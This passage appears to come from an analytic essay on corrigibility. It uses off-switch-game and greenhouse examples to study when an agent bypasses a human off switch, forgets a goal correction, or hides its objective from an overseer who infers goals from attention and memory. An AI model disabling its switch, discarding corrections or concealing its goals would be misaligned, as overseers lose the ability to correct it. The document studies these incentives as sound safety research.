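Here $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot thinks best. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's choice responds to $U$. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. An agent may be right to bypass an unreliable human. In the paper's example, a car that drives a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

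A robot that is certain of $U$ has nothing to learn from the human. It is indifferent between waiting and bypassing the switch if the human never errs, and otherwise prefers to bypass it. The main danger is certainty that the evidence doesn't justify. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, but the evidence supports only 50%. If the human errs 5% of the time, the robot calculates that acting is worth 2.96 and waiting 2.82, so it acts. At the correct 50%, acting is worth 1 and waiting 1.40.

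Another important limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its objective. If there are other sources, the robot may have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide. In the example, a robot that could find out $U$ exactly would get 1.5 this way, compared with 1.40 from waiting for the fallible human. The human would also be better off, but only if the robot interprets the evidence correctly, and the off switch is most needed when the robot misinterprets it.

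Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many possible actions.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate the human's utilities. If the human is fallible, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it remains uncertain about those utilities. The paper therefore advises against building AI systems with machine learning models that ignore uncertainty. Uncertainty alone does not guarantee that the robot will leave the switch alone, as the 90% row of the table shows.

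### Correcting a goal after the agent has filled its memory

The robot in the off-switch game can use the human's decision immediately, but some corrections arrive after an agent has discarded information the new goal requires. The greenhouse example can illustrate this, though its figures are based on invented payoffs, not an experiment.

Suppose a program expects to be the keeper, so at noon it stores only the frost reading. In the evening, the building's owner tells it to act as the trader. The price reading would have been worth 1.0 to it in that role, but the program kept none of that value and can't recover the price, even if it follows the new instruction perfectly.

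As when it learns its job in the evening, a program can allow for corrections by averaging over its possible goals. These are the values of four possible memories:

| Chance of a correction to trader | Frost only | Price only | One bit for "no frost and a high price" | Both readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

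If both goals are equally likely, storing both readings is worth 0.9, while storing the better single reading is worth 0.5. The combined record is worth 0.6, a third less than storing both. If the owner announced the goal at noon, a one-bit program could store the right reading and get the full 0.9. Receiving the goal before it fills its memory is therefore worth 0.3 to that program.

The table counts utility by whichever goal the program has in the evening, but a program that cares only about the crop would count it by its present goal. Even if it were certain that the owner would make it the trader, it would assign no value to storing the price, because its present utility function doesn't include sales.

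Such a program may also have reason to forget the correction. Suppose the instruction to trade arrives at noon, and the program has to remember it until evening. If it remembers and then leaves the heater off every night, its expected utility from the crop falls from −0.2 to −2, so forgetting the instruction raises expected utility by 1.8 under the keeper's utility function.

A program built like the robot in the off-switch game would treat "look after the crop" as evidence of what the owner wants. It would then have reason to remember the instruction, and to store the price in case the owner changed the goal. This works only if the program gives enough probability to goals other than its current one. If it is wrongly certain of its goal, it may fail to store information it would need for another goal, and may be less willing to wait for the owner's decision.

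Some corrections do no harm because the agent already records what it needs. If the owner tells the keeper that frost does twice as much damage as it thought, the keeper still needs only an accurate frost record. In the greenhouse where frost came in spells, a keeper with a heating cost of 1 counted up to three "no frost" readings in a row, and one with a cost of 2 counted only up to two. If the first keeper's cost is raised to 2, it still has all the information it needs. If the second keeper's cost is lowered to 1, it can't tell two such readings from three, but one more "no frost" reading solves the problem.

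When an agent's goal changes, the lasting damage comes from missing observations that it can't make again. An agent that archives its original observations can return to them, as Leto can with its stored conversations. There is little direct evidence of how much goal corrections harm language-model agents, because the tests that gave MemAgent its questions late also changed its tasks.

### Inferring an objective from attention

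If an agent's objective affects what it observes and remembers, an overseer could try to infer the objective from what the agent attends to. Selection theorems describe what a capable agent must know, but the same knowledge can be useful for many objectives, so it may not be enough to identify which one the agent has.

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) describes two tests of attention that the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published in 2015. An observer records how often an agent takes each action in each state across several decision problems, then uses the tests to check whether some attention cost could make this behaviour optimal for a given utility function.

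The No Improving Action Switches (NIAS) test checks whether an agent uses its information well. For each action the agent takes, no other action should have a higher expected utility, given how often each state occurs when the agent takes the original action. In one of Dean and Neligh's experiments, each bet paid off in one of two equally likely states, so to pass, students only had to choose each bet at least as often in the state where it paid off as in the other.

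NIAS alone puts only loose bounds on the stakes. When the keeper's attention cost was 2 per nat, the probability of frost was 39.6% when it heated and 0.44% when it didn't. If a missed frost is $L$ times as bad as needless heating, then heating at 39.6% is the better choice when $L$ is at least 1.5, and not heating at 0.44% is better when $L$ is at most about 226. The true value is 9. An observer who assumed a mutual-information cost could recover this value exactly, but the precision would come from that assumption.

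No Improving Attention Cycles (NIAC) compares behaviour across decision problems. Suppose the stakes triple on nights when the greenhouse holds young plants. At ordinary stakes, the information the program gathers on ordinary nights would be worth 0.5, and the information it gathers on young-plant nights would be worth 0.2. Its total gain from one night of each kind is 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1. If it swapped how it gathers information on the two kinds of night, it would gain 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.7. The swap would leave the total attention cost unchanged, whatever the cost function, so no attention cost can explain the behaviour if the program cares three times as much about young plants. The same behaviour might still be optimal for a program that doesn't care about young plants.

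According to *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021), NIAC is equivalent to an existing test of whether a consumer's purchases maximise a quasilinear utility function, which is the value of the goods minus the money spent. That test checks whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

The problem is harder when an overseer knows neither the utility function nor the attention cost. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that the tests then lose specificity, because arbitrary choices of the two can satisfy them. For example, a utility function that gives every outcome the same number passes both tests, since no change could improve anything. The paper proposes requiring the inequalities to hold by a margin. This excludes trivial answers, but the method still yields a set of possible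 utility functions and costs.

### Scrambling what an agent knows

An experimenter can also interfere with an agent's information and measure the damage. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use this method to define semantic information, the information about its environment that a system needs in order to continue existing. They measure continued existence with a viability function, usually the negative of the entropy of the system's state. Their method has three steps:

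1. Let the system and its environment run for a fixed time, and measure the system's viability at the end.
2. Start again with the same possible states of each, but remove every correlation between them. The fall in viability is the value of the information.
3. Try partial scrambles, which make the system unable to distinguish certain states of its environment. Find the one that preserves the least mutual information without changing viability. What remains is the semantic information.

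Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how long they last, so their information about their surroundings has little value. After birds hide food, moving them to random forests makes them more likely to die, because they no longer know where to find food.

In a simulation, food appeared in one of five places in a row. The agent started in the middle and knew where the food was. It could eat from one place away, so it didn't need to distinguish the three central places. Of its 2.32 bits about the food's location, only 1.37 affected its survival. The method for measuring this resembles the test for when histories can share a memory state, except that the experimenter alters the agent's information and runs the system instead of calculating the best actions.

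The method also works with a utility function in place of viability. Scrambling the keeper's record of the price does not change its expected utility, but replacing its frost record with a random bit that is set equally often lowers it from −0.2 to −1.8. This loss of 1.6 is twice the value of the frost reading, because the program still acts on the bit instead of heating every night.

But the experimenter needs a measure of success before scrambling anything. The experiment can show which information matters for saving the crop, but not whether the program's objective is to save it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert prefer viability to utility partly because it applies to any physical system and because nearly any goal requires continued existence. They acknowledge that the scientist still chooses the viability function.

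In the off-switch game, a measure that counts only whether the robot stays on can disagree with the robot's own utility function. If the robot's action is equally likely to be worth +3 or −1, an informed human will switch the robot off half the time. The first measure therefore counts waiting for the human as harmful, even though waiting raises the robot's expected utility by 0.5 compared with acting immediately.

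### Different objectives with the same memory

Even a complete account of what an agent stores may not determine its objective. A keeper that loses 2 when it fails to heat during a frost should store the same frost bit as one that loses 10,000. If storing extra information doesn't reduce its utility, the keeper may also store the price, so finding the price in its memory would not show that it cares about sales.

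Agents with opposite objectives can also need to remember the same things. Suppose a saboteur's utility function is the keeper's table with every sign reversed. It gains 10 by leaving the heater off before a frost, and 1 by heating on any night. It should therefore heat only when there is no frost, and it needs the frost reading to do so. With the reading, it gets 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 on average. Without it, its best option is to leave the heater off every night, which averages 2. The reading is worth 0.8 to the saboteur, the same as to the keeper.

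This is true of every observation when there are only two actions, because reversing the signs affects the decision just as swapping the names of the actions would. If attention uses up resources, the saboteur should also attend to the same things as the keeper. An overseer could not tell them apart by what they observe, attend to or store, but would see the difference as soon as one of them used the heater.

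An overseer can sometimes tell which of two objectives an agent has by choosing what to let it observe. The crop keeper and the display keeper value the frost reading equally, so storing it doesn't distinguish them. The overseer could instead offer a free test of the switch that may fix the display, which only the display keeper has reason to want. Accepting the test wouldn't prove that the agent is a display keeper, because a crop keeper would lose nothing by accepting and might do so too. A display keeper might also decline if it expected the overseer to remove the switch after seeing its interest.
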